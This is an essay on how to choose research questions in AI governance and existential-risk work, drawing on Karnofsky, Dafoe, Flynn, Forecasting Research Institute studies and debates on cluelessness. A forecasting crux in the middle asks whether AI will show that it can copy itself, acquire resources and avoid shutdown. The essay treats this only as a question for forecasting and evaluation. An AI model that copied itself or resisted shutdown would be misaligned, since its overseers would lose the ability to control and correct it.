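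Unlike Daniel, Karnofsky would often rather tackle the whole question than study a small part of it. He thinks reports on one historical case or one definition are reasonable, especially as practice, but that someone working directly on the main question learns to skip details that don't affect the answer. His example is a report that estimates when transformative AI will arrive by comparing the computation needed to train it with various biological quantities. The report covered many important subquestions only briefly, but it showed other people which ones were worth studying, and they have since written reports on some of them.

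He and Daniel may also differ on how much inside knowledge this work requires. According to a reply below Karnofsky's list, some exposure to the relevant institutions is important, but talking to insiders can provide it. Several years of working there are not always necessary, because each additional year adds less.

### Planning for AI in a world like today's

Later in 2022, Karnofsky proposed a second way to make broad questions manageable, which he called nearcasting. It means trying to answer strategic questions about transformative AI by assuming that it arrives in a world otherwise much like today's. The name comes from "nowcasting", as when the election forecasting site FiveThirtyEight used to estimate who would win an election held that day, which is easier than predicting the result months ahead.

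In his main scenario, the leaders of an imaginary company called Magma have good reason to believe they can build transformative AI within about a year. They would train it by having people approve or disapprove of what it does on a wide range of tasks. Magma can delay deploying a system by 6 to 24 months for safety without a competitor releasing a similar but less safe one in the meantime. AI has more commercial uses than it did in 2022, but nobody can yet see much of what happens inside a model, and the world has otherwise changed little.

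These assumptions turn "how can we reduce the risk from AI?" into a question about what one company should do with known methods in a limited time. Karnofsky first asks which safety measures Magma could use and how well they would work. He then asks when Magma should deploy its systems and what it should use them for, given that it doesn't know exactly how safe they are or how close its rivals are. He hopes to use the answers to work out what would be most useful to do today. The last step is to relax the assumptions and see which conclusions still hold.

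Karnofsky argues that planning for transformative AI to arrive soon is especially useful, because in that case the assumptions are more likely to hold and people will have less time to think. Repeating the exercise every few years would also show how its conclusions change as the world does. He admits that this is poor feedback, but little else is available. It shows only whether a conclusion lasted, not whether it was right. A reader objected to the name "nearcasting" on similar grounds, since nearcasters, unlike nowcasters, have no record of successful predictions.

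A more specific weakness of the scenario is that it implies an extremely fast transition, because transformative AI is only a year away and the world has barely changed. Karnofsky expects the real transition to be more gradual. *The first type of transformative AI?*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues against focusing heavily on futures in which AI changes little until extremely advanced agents appear. Forethought thinks present systems are already close to those that could bring about other important changes. If so, Magma might have to make its choices in a world that earlier AI had already transformed. Karnofsky can partly answer this because he treats the scenario as a starting point, but that doesn't help anyone who adopts the recommendations and never relaxes the assumptions.

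### The strategy behind a specific question

Everyone who picks a specific question follows some strategy, even if they have never written it down. For example, a researcher may do an excellent study of trust between Washington and Beijing without examining the belief that their rivalry adds to existential risk.

Similarly, Rozendal noticed that Daniel's examples of easy wins were all about AI, except perhaps the item on China, and asked whether he thought easy wins existed only in AI. Daniel said that AI probably came to mind because he had been thinking about it most recently, and that he strongly suspected there were easy wins in other areas too. He had not compared the risks before making his list, which reflects what he had been working on.

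A hidden mistake can make good tactical work harmful. In the version of programme A with a 5% chance of backfiring, a tactical study that makes everything the programme does a fifth more effective adds 0.02 to its average benefit. But if the idea behind the programme is wrong, the study increases the harm from 0.28 to about 0.34. The researchers probably wouldn't notice, because they would be measuring how well the programme persuades officials, which would be the same in either case. More generally, researchers can use feedback on a narrow question to check their answer, but rarely to check whether the question was worth asking.

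Factual work can also leave a central assumption untested. One economist complains that the report on biological quantities and a later study of how quickly AI might improve both assume that developers could reach transformative AI just by using more computing power. Better data on the price of computing would make such forecasts more precise, but would not test that assumption. The economist also argues that whether work concerns strategy or implementation is separate from whether it gets good feedback. Much of the work at Epoch, an organisation that gathers data on trends in AI, is strategic and still gets good feedback. Researchers who want work they can check therefore don't have to give up broad questions.

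This problem affects some specific questions more than others. Figures on spending and computing power are useful to people who want to slow AI down, people who want to speed up careful developers, and people who only want to know when to expect it. A fact that adds 0.01 under every strategy the foundation might adopt is worth more than a tactic that adds 0.02 under only one, unless the foundation is at least 50% likely to choose that strategy. Daniel's argument is therefore stronger for factual projects than for tactical ones.

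The choice between these kinds of project matters more in AI safety now that there are many more of them. In 80,000 Hours' 2025 interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky, who by then worked at the AI company Anthropic, said that most people in the field could once only theorise or try to persuade others to care, but that there were now large numbers of concrete projects with clear goals that people could start at once. But a project with a clear goal may still not be worth doing. For example, helping a careful company stay ahead of its rivals makes sense if alignment is fairly easy, but could make matters worse if alignment is so hard that all companies need to slow down. Anyone taking on such a project is relying on an answer to the first question on Karnofsky's 2022 list, and could write that answer down so that others can challenge it.

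## The case for following fit and building a field

Karnofsky could list dozens of concrete projects in 2025 because other people had turned many vague worries about AI into definite tasks. The field was much less developed when Allan Dafoe of the Centre for the Governance of AI gave the interview *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, by Wiblin and Harris (2018). When Wiblin asked which question was most important to deal with quickly, Dafoe answered that some problems matter more than others, but that nobody yet knew which core problems were precise and self-contained enough to concentrate on. He therefore advised newcomers not to hunt for the "highest-leverage, most-neglected problem".

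The importance, tractability and neglectedness formula is hard to apply when researchers can't say where a problem begins and ends, because they can't count the people working on it or estimate what share of it another year of work would solve.

Dafoe suggested that newcomers get a general sense of the research and then ask what they are comparatively good at, what interests them most, whether they have an idea that others have missed, and which community of scholars or policymakers would suit them. With advice from people already in the field, they can then look for a modular project, one they can finish without first settling everything around it. His examples include case studies of past attempts to control or share a technology, such as the 1946 plans for international control of atomic energy. Economists could model races between developers, and others could study public opinion or design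 institutions.

Dafoe was talking to people who already wanted to work on AI governance. His questions help them find a place within that field, but don't help anyone decide whether to work on AI, pandemics or nuclear war.

### Differences in skill

A hypothetical example with two researchers shows how fit can matter more than the level of research. The figures are the value of a year's work, in arbitrary units.

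| | Strategy | Specific problems |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Philosopher | 12 | 3 |
| China specialist | 4 | 9 |
| Average | 8 | 6 |

Strategy research is worth a third more on average. If both researchers did strategy for that reason, they would produce 16 units a year between them, compared with 21 if each did the work that suited them better.

Comparative advantage can also lead people away from the work they do best. Suppose an institute has one post in strategy, one on specific problems, and two candidates. The first would produce 12 units in strategy or 10 on specific problems, and the second 9 or 4. The first candidate is better at both jobs and best at strategy, but the institute gets 19 units if she takes the specific post and only 16 if she takes the strategy one. She can't learn this from her own talents alone, because it depends on who else is available. Dafoe therefore wanted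 the community to help match the whole range of people to the whole range of problems.

Newcomers often don't know what they are good at. Suppose someone has an even chance of resembling the philosopher or the China specialist in the table, and expects to work for ten years. If they chose strategy for its higher average and stayed with it for all ten years, they would produce 80 units on average. If they tried strategy for a year and moved to specific problems if it went badly, they would produce about 102, assuming a year is long enough to tell. Muehlhauser (2021), who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, gives similar advice in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*. He thought that while strategy remained so unclear, people should choose projects partly for what they would learn about themselves and the skills they would develop.

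Fit matters less if people can retrain. Dafoe thought that even people without the most useful backgrounds could probably retrain within a year. If the China specialist could raise her output in strategy from 4 units a year to 10 after the first year, she would produce 94 units over ten years by switching and 90 by staying.

### Research as a product and as field-building

In a 2020 essay, Dafoe gave another reason not to choose topics only for their answers. In his account, researchers first build up assets, which can later improve the decisions of other people, such as company heads, generals and diplomats. These assets include insights and technical solutions, but also competent advisers, a shared understanding of the danger, and the reputation that gets an expert a hearing.

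According to what Dafoe calls the product model, a study is valuable mainly for its answer. This model suits applied research on a well-defined problem, such as developing a COVID-19 vaccine. According to the field-building model, most of the value comes from what research does for researchers and their field. Researchers gain expertise, contacts and authority, and the field gets better at finding and training new people. Dafoe estimates that about 80% of the value of AI governance research lies outside the answers. For AI safety research, he thinks the answers account for more of the value, but still less than half. He gives no calculation for either estimate.

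Dafoe's main example is the attempt to control nuclear weapons. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913, which helped the physicist Leo Szilard anticipate a dangerous arms race. But when governments discussed international control in 1945 and 1946, the result depended on details that nobody could have foreseen in 1913, including disputes over Eastern Europe and the characters of Truman and Stalin. A plan from 1913 would have been little use, but experts who understood the physics or the diplomacy could adapt what they knew, if the people in power trusted them. Dafoe expects that any plan for international control of AI written many years ahead will almost certainly fail too, but he thinks people learn a great deal by trying to write one.

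The two models lead to different choices of topic. A researcher following the product model would pick the question whose answer would most improve a decision, check that someone was likely to use the answer, and drop the question if another group was about to publish. A researcher following the field-building model could study a question others were already working on, as long as it taught her things useful in many possible futures and earned her the respect of people whose trust she would need. If her study of trust between Washington and Beijing became obsolete, she would still understand how earlier talks had failed and know some of the people involved.

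Dafoe nevertheless thinks that most researchers should probably concentrate on producing good answers. Similarly, governments award grants for basic science on the merits of the research, although much of the benefit to the country is a supply of trained people. Dafoe also thinks the product model becomes a better guide as a problem grows clearer and more urgent, for example when someone has to draft the constitution of an important new institution.

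### Disentangling a field

Modular projects exist only if somebody has separated them from the questions around them. Flynn (2017), who managed FHI's AI strategy programme at the time, called this work "disentanglement research" in *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy*. He used the term for research in an area where the main concepts, questions and methods are still poorly defined, and he named Bostrom as someone who is excellent at it. Flynn has since marked the post as no longer endorsed, but the EA Forum's entry *Disentanglement research* still uses his definition.

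One of his reviewers, Ben Garfinkel, gave the example of what the arrival of advanced AI might look like. AI might improve steadily, as industrial machinery did, or jump suddenly from roughly present-day systems to ones better than people at nearly everything. Garfinkel thought something in between was more likely, and noted that people with different views had found it hard even to explain them to one another. A good list of scenarios would let researchers say that a policy helps in scenarios A and B but not in C. An economist could then study the policy in scenario A without deciding which scenario was most likely. In late 2022, *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* similarly divided the question of what the field should aim for into 53 possible goals. It asked 229 people how they would feel about funding for each, and 107 replied.

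Flynn didn't know what makes people good at disentangling. He had tried and failed, and had watched people he considered much more capable struggle. He compared it to an aptitude for languages or mechanics, which may not correlate with other talents. He thought good work was easy to recognise once finished, but that the only reliable sign beforehand was a record of earlier success, which newcomers don't have. He encouraged people unsure of their ability to attempt a disentangling question and see how it went. A reader proposed a quicker test, in which a proven researcher such as Bostrom would set a vague question and applicants would answer it in a page or two.

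Another reader shared Daniel's view that strategists need inside knowledge more than conceptual skill. This reader, who knew the medical establishment well, expected that if ten clever effective altruists produced a neat set of hypotheses about it, someone with years of experience could refute them in minutes. Muehlhauser's advice is partly in line with this. He says most people should study many relevant subjects, talk to veterans of the field, and work in an important government or a leading AI company before attempting research to clarify strategy. Alternatively, they can take a narrow question from someone closer to having that experience.

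### How many people a field can absorb

Flynn believed that a shortage of people who could disentangle questions was holding up almost everyone else. If each disentangler produces five workable projects a year, and each project occupies one other researcher for a year, four disentanglers can keep twenty researchers busy. A twenty-first researcher would have nothing useful to do, while a fifth disentangler would create work for five more. But if the field had only twelve other researchers, eight projects a year would already go unused, and a fifth disentangler would only add to them.

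The size of the shortage therefore depends on how many well-defined questions remain unanswered. Flynn thought this was central to his reviewers' disagreement about how important disentangling was. He expected that most people, even very talented ones, would find it hard to contribute directly for some time, and advised them to build their skills and seek influential positions in the meantime. Dafoe agreed that disentangling was his group's highest priority and was hard to do at scale. But he thought there were already enough clear questions for historians, forecasters and scholars of international relations to start work.

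Muehlhauser describes a related obstacle. Few people share his concern for the very long term, so he would like to fund others to do research that clarifies strategy. But he finds it hard to define projects that would still produce the answers he needs.

This limit seems to have eased slowly. *Long-term AI policy strategy research and implementation*, a career review posted in 2021, said the field still needed disentangling so that others could contribute, and *Components of strategic clarity* (2022) reported similar calls. The projects Karnofsky described to Wiblin suggest the shortage had eased by 2025. Grantmaking may now be the scarce skill. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a 2026 post from the funder Coefficient Giving, dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars within several years, but very few people are available to find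 and vet projects. Coefficient Giving is using the post to recruit grantmakers, so it has an interest in stressing the shortage. If the post is right, someone who chose a career in 2017 to fill the field's most urgent gap would have found a different gap by the time she was experienced. Skills useful in several roles are a safer choice when training takes years.

### One career and a whole budget

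Unlike an individual with one career, a funder can support work at every level. Muehlhauser's programme funded research to clarify which goals to pursue and work on the few goals that already seemed clearly worthwhile. It also paid for broad field-building, such as scholarships and professional networks, and for training and advising people who might later influence AI.

Spreading money across approaches makes sense when each has diminishing returns. Uncertainty about which will work isn't enough to justify it. If each extra dollar given to an approach achieved as much as the last, a funder 60% confident in one approach and 40% confident in another would do best on average by giving everything to the first, assuming that each would be equally valuable if it worked.

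Expertise often works this way. Suppose a future crisis will call for knowledge of one of ten subjects, and a single expert will be enough. One subject has a 19% chance of being needed, and the other nine have a 9% chance each. If ten researchers all choose the most likely subject, there is an 81% chance that nobody will be ready. A funder who pays for one expert in each subject ensures that someone will be, even though the other nine won't be needed. A researcher who considers only her own chance of being useful would pick the most likely subject even if it were crowded, so individual choices need some coordination.

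Dafoe also favours a broad portfolio for AI governance, but he recognises that it makes setting priorities harder. A funder has to decide how much weight to give each subject, instead of ruling out most of them and comparing the few that remain.

### When to stop building, and what to build for

Field-building has no obvious stopping point. Suppose a researcher can spend a year either doing research or recruiting someone who will do research every year from then on. If the important decisions are ten years away, recruiting gives up one year of research and gains nine. The loss and the gain are equal only when two years are left. If nobody knows the date but the decisions have a 10% chance of arriving each year, the expected wait is always about ten years. The same calculation then favours recruiting every year, and if everyone follows it, the decisions arrive before anyone has done any research.

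In practice, recruits become harder to find and train as a field grows, so recruiting stops being worthwhile sooner than this. Dafoe's advice to build the field mainly by doing good research also reduces the problem, but his own group still had it. He said in 2018 that speaking at events and building the community had left the group too little time to develop ideas its members already had.

Following one's interests also risks choosing a much less important topic. People probably work harder on topics they enjoy, but a researcher who is twice as productive on a topic worth a tenth as much achieves only a fifth of the good. Academic habits can add to this risk. Dafoe noted that some branches of political science prefer numbers and experiments, which are hard to apply to the future, and argued that the question should guide the research instead of the method. He compared this to looking for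 lost keys where you think you dropped them, even if the light is better elsewhere. His advice to consider one's background and preferred community could easily encourage people to stay with questions that suit their usual methods. His main safeguard is to check that other people agree a project would be useful, but this works only if they are willing to voice their doubts.

Influential experts can also spread mistakes. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American atomic bomb project, controlled much of the information about nuclear weapons and the world's uranium supplies. According to Dafoe, this allowed him to promote the false belief among American decision-makers that their nuclear monopoly would last a long time. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. A field that trains hundreds of advisers around a mistaken strategy could do similar damage, so someone has to keep testing the strategy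 while the field grows. If field-builders wait until decisions have to be made, they will be asking advisers to question ideas they have built their careers on.

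## Whether anyone can tell how much an answer would change

Anyone who chooses a research question has to guess how much the answer will change what people do. The hypothetical foundation's numbers for the accuracy of the strategy study and the chance of acting on it were made up. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict events, has tried to get comparable numbers from real people. It asked experts and forecasters which events would change their estimates of the risk from AI, and by how much.

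### What would change forecasters' minds

FRI began with a disagreement that discussion had failed to resolve. In a 2022 tournament, specialists and "superforecasters" (generalists with a record of unusually accurate predictions) estimated the chances of various threats to humanity. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion hardly changed either side's views, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

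Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly absorbed the arguments for concern. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a smaller, more intensive project that FRI ran in April and May 2023 to find out. The sceptical group had nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The concerned group had eleven AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

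For eight weeks the participants read, debated on a forum and met in pairs over video. In each call, the two participants summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes. A crux here is a question whose answer would change someone's estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100. Usually, events will settle the question by 2030. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants and researchers suggested about 250 ideas. From these, the researchers wrote 33 questions for ten-minute forecasts and four for forecasts that took about an hour.

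The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of catastrophe rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said they did so because of how policymakers and the public had responded to AI. Since each group could summarise the other's arguments well, Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that misunderstanding explains most of the gap.

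To rank the cruxes, they measured how much of a person's uncertainty an answer would remove on average. They call this the value of information, but "informativeness" is a clearer name because the measure doesn't involve a decision. If someone puts the chance of catastrophe at p, her uncertainty is

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

This is zero when she is certain either way and highest when p is 50%. Let c be the chance she gives to the crux event, p₁ her estimate of catastrophe if the event happens, and p₀ her estimate if it doesn't. Then

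informativeness = H(p) − [c × H(p₁) + (1 − c) × H(p₀)]

The researchers asked participants for p, c and p₁. These determine p₀, because p₁ and p₀, weighted by their chances, have to average p.

In one example, Alice puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will show by 2030 that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. If it does, she would raise her estimate to 28%, so to be consistent she would have to lower it to about 15.7% if it doesn't. Learning whether AI does this by 2030 would remove about 2% of her uncertainty, on a scale where 100% means knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen.

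The next table shows the share of uncertainty that some of the questions would remove for the median member of each group.

| Question to be settled by 2030 | Concerned | Sceptics |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Will at least three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk? | 2.43% | 0.00% |
| Will two major powers be officially at war with each other for at least a year? | 2.04% | 0.00% |
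| Will testers find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown? | 1.35% | 0.90% |
| Will the median superforecaster put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more? | 0.43% | 1.15% |
| Will top superforecasters be over 90% sure that a technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100? | 0.00% | 0.45% |
| Will US economic growth average at least 4% a year from 2023? | 0.00% | 0.00% |

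The testers in the third question are METR, an organisation that checks AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group. Rosenberg and colleagues also measured how much closer each answer would bring the two groups, and this question was one of the best. For the median pair of one person from each group, its answer would reduce the gap between their estimates from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%.

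The figures are so low partly because a sceptic's possible future estimates have to average out to her current one. If she puts the risk at 0.1%, she can't also give herself more than a 10% chance of later putting it above 1%. Asking about one question at a time may also understate the combined effect of several answers. Rosenberg and colleagues didn't ask how people would respond if several surprising things happened, and answers can be worth much more in combination, as they were with the two conditions behind programme C.

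The figures are higher for each participant's own best question. By their own forecasts, the median concerned participant's best question would remove 5.3% of her uncertainty, and the median sceptic's would remove 9.5%. But the highest of many noisy forecasts tends to be too high, and each participant's best question was picked from more than thirty forecasts, most of them made in ten minutes. As an example of the noise, participants answered two almost identical versions of the METR question, and the sceptics' median was 0.05% in the ten-minute version and 0.90% in the longer one.

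### What the cruxes suggest about choosing research

For each group, the most informative question was whether people who now share its view would change their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is most likely because participants would take such a change as a sign of surprising new evidence. The question is therefore a good indicator, but it doesn't help a funder choose a study, because she needs to know what that evidence would be.

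The METR question is more useful to her. The sceptics mostly found theoretical arguments for AI risk unpersuasive but said they would respond to demonstrations of dangerous abilities in real systems. If the testers found nothing by 2030, the concerned group would worry less. A funder trying to inform both groups would therefore do better to pay for tests of AI systems than for another general argument. This supports the case for specific, grounded questions, but only for audiences like these 22 people, whom FRI selected because they disagreed.

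Broader questions helped show what the two groups disagreed about. Both thought AI would very likely surpass people at most economically relevant thinking by 2100 (the median was 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group). When FRI asked about the next thousand years and counted outcomes such as a halving of the population or very low well-being, the sceptics' median probability of a bad outcome was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. The concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. Much of the disagreement is therefore about timing, which none of the questions about 2030 would settle.

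*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) tried a different way of finding informative questions. The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each named events that were at least 10% likely and would greatly change their estimate of the chance that AI reduces humanity to fewer than 5,000 people before 2100. Some of the events depended on earlier ones, which gives the method its name. The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions, and eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how it would change their estimate of the risk.

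McCaslin and colleagues then compared 13 of these questions with ten popular questions about AI from two forecasting sites. Nine of the 13 were more informative than any of the popular ones. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. The most informative question was whether AI would cause deaths on a large scale and the response would be ineffectual. Learning the answer would remove 6.34% of a forecaster's uncertainty on average, compared with 0.28% for the best popular question.

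People can therefore get better at finding informative questions, but the questions from forecasting sites were easy to beat. Those sites don't choose questions for how much they reveal about extinction, and their users are free to forecast whatever interests them. One person can also greatly change an average over eight people. If seven expected to lose 0.1% of their uncertainty and the eighth expected to lose half, the average would also be 6.34%. All eight were relatively sceptical about the risk, and they made quick judgements about very unlikely and distant events. The method also takes a lot of work, so McCaslin and colleagues recommend the full version only for especially important topics with large research budgets.

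*Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests borrowing another person's breakdown of a problem and filling in one's own probabilities. This could reveal that someone had rated a question as uninformative only because she had never thought about how it might matter.

Both projects measured how people expect to change their minds, which may differ from how they actually will. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking, once the questions begin to resolve in 2030, whether forecasters respond as they predicted. More people can now forecast four of the most informative questions, which are included in Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a series on a public forecasting site.

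### Changing a belief without changing a plan

Even an accurate forecast of how much a belief would change doesn't show how that change would affect a decision. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the best individual scores with two examples, each involving a crux with a 20% chance of happening. A concerned person who puts the risk from AI at 25% would lower her estimate to 6.2% if her crux happened and raise it to 29.7% if it didn't. A sceptic at 1% would go up to 3.37% if her crux happened and down to 0.41% if it didn't. The sceptic's crux is nearly twice as informative as the concerned person's.

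Now suppose each of them can fund either an AI programme that removes a tenth of the risk from AI or a pandemic programme that removes 1 percentage point of risk. The concerned person starts with the AI programme, which is worth 2.5 points to her. If her crux happens, it is worth only 0.62 points, so she switches and gains 0.38. This has a 20% chance of happening, so the answer is worth 0.076 points. The sceptic's question is more informative, but its answer is worth nothing to this decision because she starts with the pandemic programme and would keep it whatever she learned, since the AI programme would never be worth more than 0.337 points.

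People can also disagree about a probability but agree about what to do. One of the sceptics wrote that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity should lead to the same policy response as a 25% chance, because both are far too high. If policymakers agreed, finding out which figure was right would not change their policy, though it might affect how much they spent.

The forecasts also can't show which policies would help. If the US government passes strict rules on AI, a forecaster might become more worried even if she believes the rules reduce the risk, because governments tend to act when a danger has become obvious. Rosenberg and colleagues think most participants answered this way, considering everything they would learn about the world from the event, but a funder needs to know the effect of the rules themselves.

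*Improving judgments of existential risk* argues that even modest gains in information, limited to plans one to five years ahead, would save an enormous number of lives in expectation. With billions of lives at stake, a small improvement could indeed save many, but only if it leads someone with money or authority to act differently. A funder could test this more directly by asking decision-makers what they would do, as well as what they would believe, after each possible result.

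### Cluelessness and unawareness

The difficulty described so far is practical, and larger studies could reduce it. Some philosophers doubt that anyone can make these estimates at all when the aim is to do the most good over the whole future. In a 2016 paper, Hilary Greaves examined cluelessness, which means having no adequate grounds for judging whether an act's total consequences are better or worse than an alternative's.

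Greaves and William MacAskill note in the 2019 version of *The Case for Strong Longtermism* that even a trivial decision, such as when to cross a road, can affect which people are later born. The effects of those people's lives, and of their descendants' lives, will almost certainly outweigh the decision's short-term effects. Greaves considers such cases fairly harmless because nobody has any reason to think that crossing now will lead to better people than crossing a minute later, so the unforeseen effects cancel out on average.

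She finds other cases much harder. A foundation that funds talks between two governments may have good reasons to think the talks will build trust, and other good reasons to think they will alert each side to how powerful the technology is. These two sets of reasons don't mirror each other the way the possible effects of crossing a road do, so the foundation can't assume they cancel out. It may also have no principled way to weigh them.

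DiGiovanni (2025) argues in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* that people can't conceive of many of the futures that matter, which makes the usual expected-value calculation ill-suited to impartial altruism. He proposes a modified expected value that includes a "catch-all" for every possibility people haven't thought of. Since nobody can say precisely how likely or how good these possibilities are, the result is a range instead of a single number. He thinks the ranges for two strategies aimed at the long-term future are too wide to say which is better.

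DiGiovanni rejects, as a general rule, the obvious reply that unknown effects cancel out, like those of crossing the road. He argues that each new discovery gives people some reason to expect others like it. If researchers keep finding hidden drawbacks in a type of programme, they should more strongly suspect that there are others. They may also have reasons to expect hidden benefits, but he sees no ground for assuming that the two are exactly equal.

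Critics reply that people should then revise their estimates in whichever direction the evidence points and act on the new best guess. They argue that a funder still has to choose what to do with her money, even if she uses a range. DiGiovanni accepts this but denies that a number made up to settle the choice gives her an impartial reason to prefer one option. He suggests that she could still rely on other values, such as honesty or compassion.

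### When the calculation leaves something out

If each option's average is a range and the ranges overlap, the value-of-information formula may have no highest average to pick, and therefore no single answer. If the model leaves out some of an option's effects, the formula does give an answer, but it may be wrong.

The foundation's choice between programmes A and B shows how an estimate of a study's value can go wrong. A removes 0.10 points of risk, while B has a 30% chance of removing 0.30 and otherwise does nothing. A study that settled whether B works was worth 0.06 points. Suppose A also has effects that nobody has thought of, which change its benefit by k points, where k can be negative. If the foundation knew that k was 0.20, the study would be worth nothing, because A would remove 0.30 points, which is the most B could remove.

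The foundation doesn't know about k, so it will still switch whenever the study shows that B works, and it will lose A's hidden effects. The study's true value is therefore 0.06 − 0.3k. If k is 0.30, the study leaves the foundation worse off by an average of 0.03 points, even though it is right about B. Correct research can do harm in this way, just as the altruist's second thoughts about veganism took her further from her final view.

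The foundation may not need a precise figure for k. The study does good on average as long as the average value of k is below 0.20, which is twice A's known benefit. If B has hidden effects too, k can stand for the difference between the two programmes. DiGiovanni rejects the symmetry that would put the average at exactly zero, but the foundation can commission the study on the much weaker assumption that the average is below 0.20.

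He could still say that averages above 0.20 are as reasonable as averages below it. How convincing this is depends on the aim. If A is meant to prevent wars over the next twenty years, people can check how often the hidden effects of similar programmes were twice as large as the known ones. If the foundation counts everything that happens over the next million years, no such record exists, and k could be far larger than 0.20 in either direction. His argument is strongest against people who try to maximise total good across all time. It is weaker against someone who only wants to get through this century without a catastrophe, although she may still overlook ways her programme could cause one.

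### Funding research because so much is unknown

Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, treat uncertainty as a reason to fund research. They argue that the best things society can do now are mostly those with the best effects on the far future. They assume that $100 spent on malaria bed nets saves 0.025 lives, and compare this with their estimates of what other spending achieves under three estimates of how many people and other sentient beings the future will contain on average.

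| Expected number of future beings | Additional lives per $100 on asteroid detection | Equivalent lives saved per $100 on AI safety |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| 10²⁴ | 300,000 | 1 trillion |
| 10¹⁸ | 0.3 | 1 million |
| 10¹⁴ | 0.00003 | 100 |

Asteroid detection is better than bed nets in the first two rows and far worse in the third, so the choice between them depends on the answer to a very broad question, how many beings to expect in the future. That answer doesn't change the choice between bed nets and AI safety, because even the lowest figure for AI safety is 4,000 times the benchmark. But the AI figures assume that AI has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe this century and that $1 billion would prevent 1% of such catastrophes. Greaves and MacAskill consider these assumptions conservative, though they accept that no hard quantitative evidence supports estimates of this kind.

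Their argument for research applies even if all these figures are wrong. They suppose that, on present evidence, no direct attempt to improve the far future does more good than bed nets, but that with enough further information, at least one would very probably turn out to be much better. Society could then pay for research to find out which one. This could do far more good than the bed nets if later governments or philanthropists took the results into account. They call funding such research a "meta" option, and mention saving money for later use as another.

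The reasoning is sound if its assumptions are true. It needs only one good option, so it doesn't conflict with *The scope of longtermism* (Thorstad 2021), which suggests that the far future settles fewer decisions than many longtermists think. Greaves and MacAskill say the argument fails only if every present option has a negligible effect on the expected value of the far future, and it is nearly certain that no better option will appear later or could be found through research.

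That test is demanding for someone who thinks the effects of present actions fade over time. DiGiovanni instead thinks the effects may be huge, but that nobody can say whether they are good or bad on balance. He would dispute the second supposition, because it assumes that further research would make estimates definite enough to rank the options. Another decade of research might add so many considerations on both sides that the ranges stayed as wide as before.

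He also applies his objection to research itself. Research shared selectively has fewer side effects than building a large movement, but it can still draw attention to a strategy worse than what people would otherwise have done, or delay something urgent that would have worked. He thinks these effects look negligible only because people concentrate on the results they intend. If a study can influence the far future enough to be worth funding, its side effects could be as large as its intended effects.

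This last point holds if the goal is the total good across all time. But it applies equally to refusing to fund the study, so it gives no reason to prefer inaction. It doesn't favour specific questions over broad ones either, since a study of one treaty clause also has unforeseen effects. To show that research is a good option, its supporters need evidence that studies make estimates more definite rather than just adding considerations. DiGiovanni would need to show that the ranges would stay too wide whatever evidence researchers could realistically collect. FRI could help with part of this by asking forecasters in its surveys for ranges as well as single figures, and by repeating the surveys as events unfold.

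### Better-informed people who act badly

Greaves and MacAskill's condition that later decision-makers take due note of the results is harder to meet than it sounds. FRI's participants spent weeks on the best arguments from the other side and hardly changed their views. New findings may have more effect, since the participants mostly exchanged arguments and the sceptics expected to respond more to demonstrations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had worked with their academic opponents. About 34% reported a change of belief, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated. These figures are self-reported, and scholars who agree to work with an opponent may be more open-minded than most.

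Low uptake only reduces the value of research, but research can do harm if people respond to it badly. Suppose a study finds an option ten times as good as the one donors now fund, but some donors who respond misapply the finding and do as much harm as applying it correctly would do good. If the current option does one unit of good, each donor who applies the finding correctly adds nine units, and each who misapplies it subtracts eleven. The study is then harmful on average if more than 45% of those who respond misapply the finding. The number who respond affects only the size of the total benefit or harm. Anyone who expects informed people to act badly therefore has to estimate what share of those who respond will do so, separately from uptake.

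Well-meaning people can do harm when any one of them can act alone. Suppose only one organisation has thought of a harmful and irreversible project, and there is a 20% chance that the organisation will wrongly judge the project to be good and go ahead. Researchers then publish a study that halves this chance but tells four other organisations about the project. If all five judge independently, each with a 10% chance of going ahead, there is a 41% chance that at least one does. The study roughly doubles the danger, even though it leaves each organisation better informed than the first one was.

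*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* discusses this problem, which would disappear if all the organisations made the same estimate of the project's benefits. A theorem by Robert Aumann shows that perfectly rational people who start from the same assumptions and know one another's conclusions can't disagree, but real people start from different assumptions, as FRI's two groups did. Organisations that understand the problem can still protect themselves without talking to one another, just as sensible bidders at an auction lower their bids because the winner is usually whoever overestimated the most. In the example, each organisation would demand much stronger evidence before going ahead.

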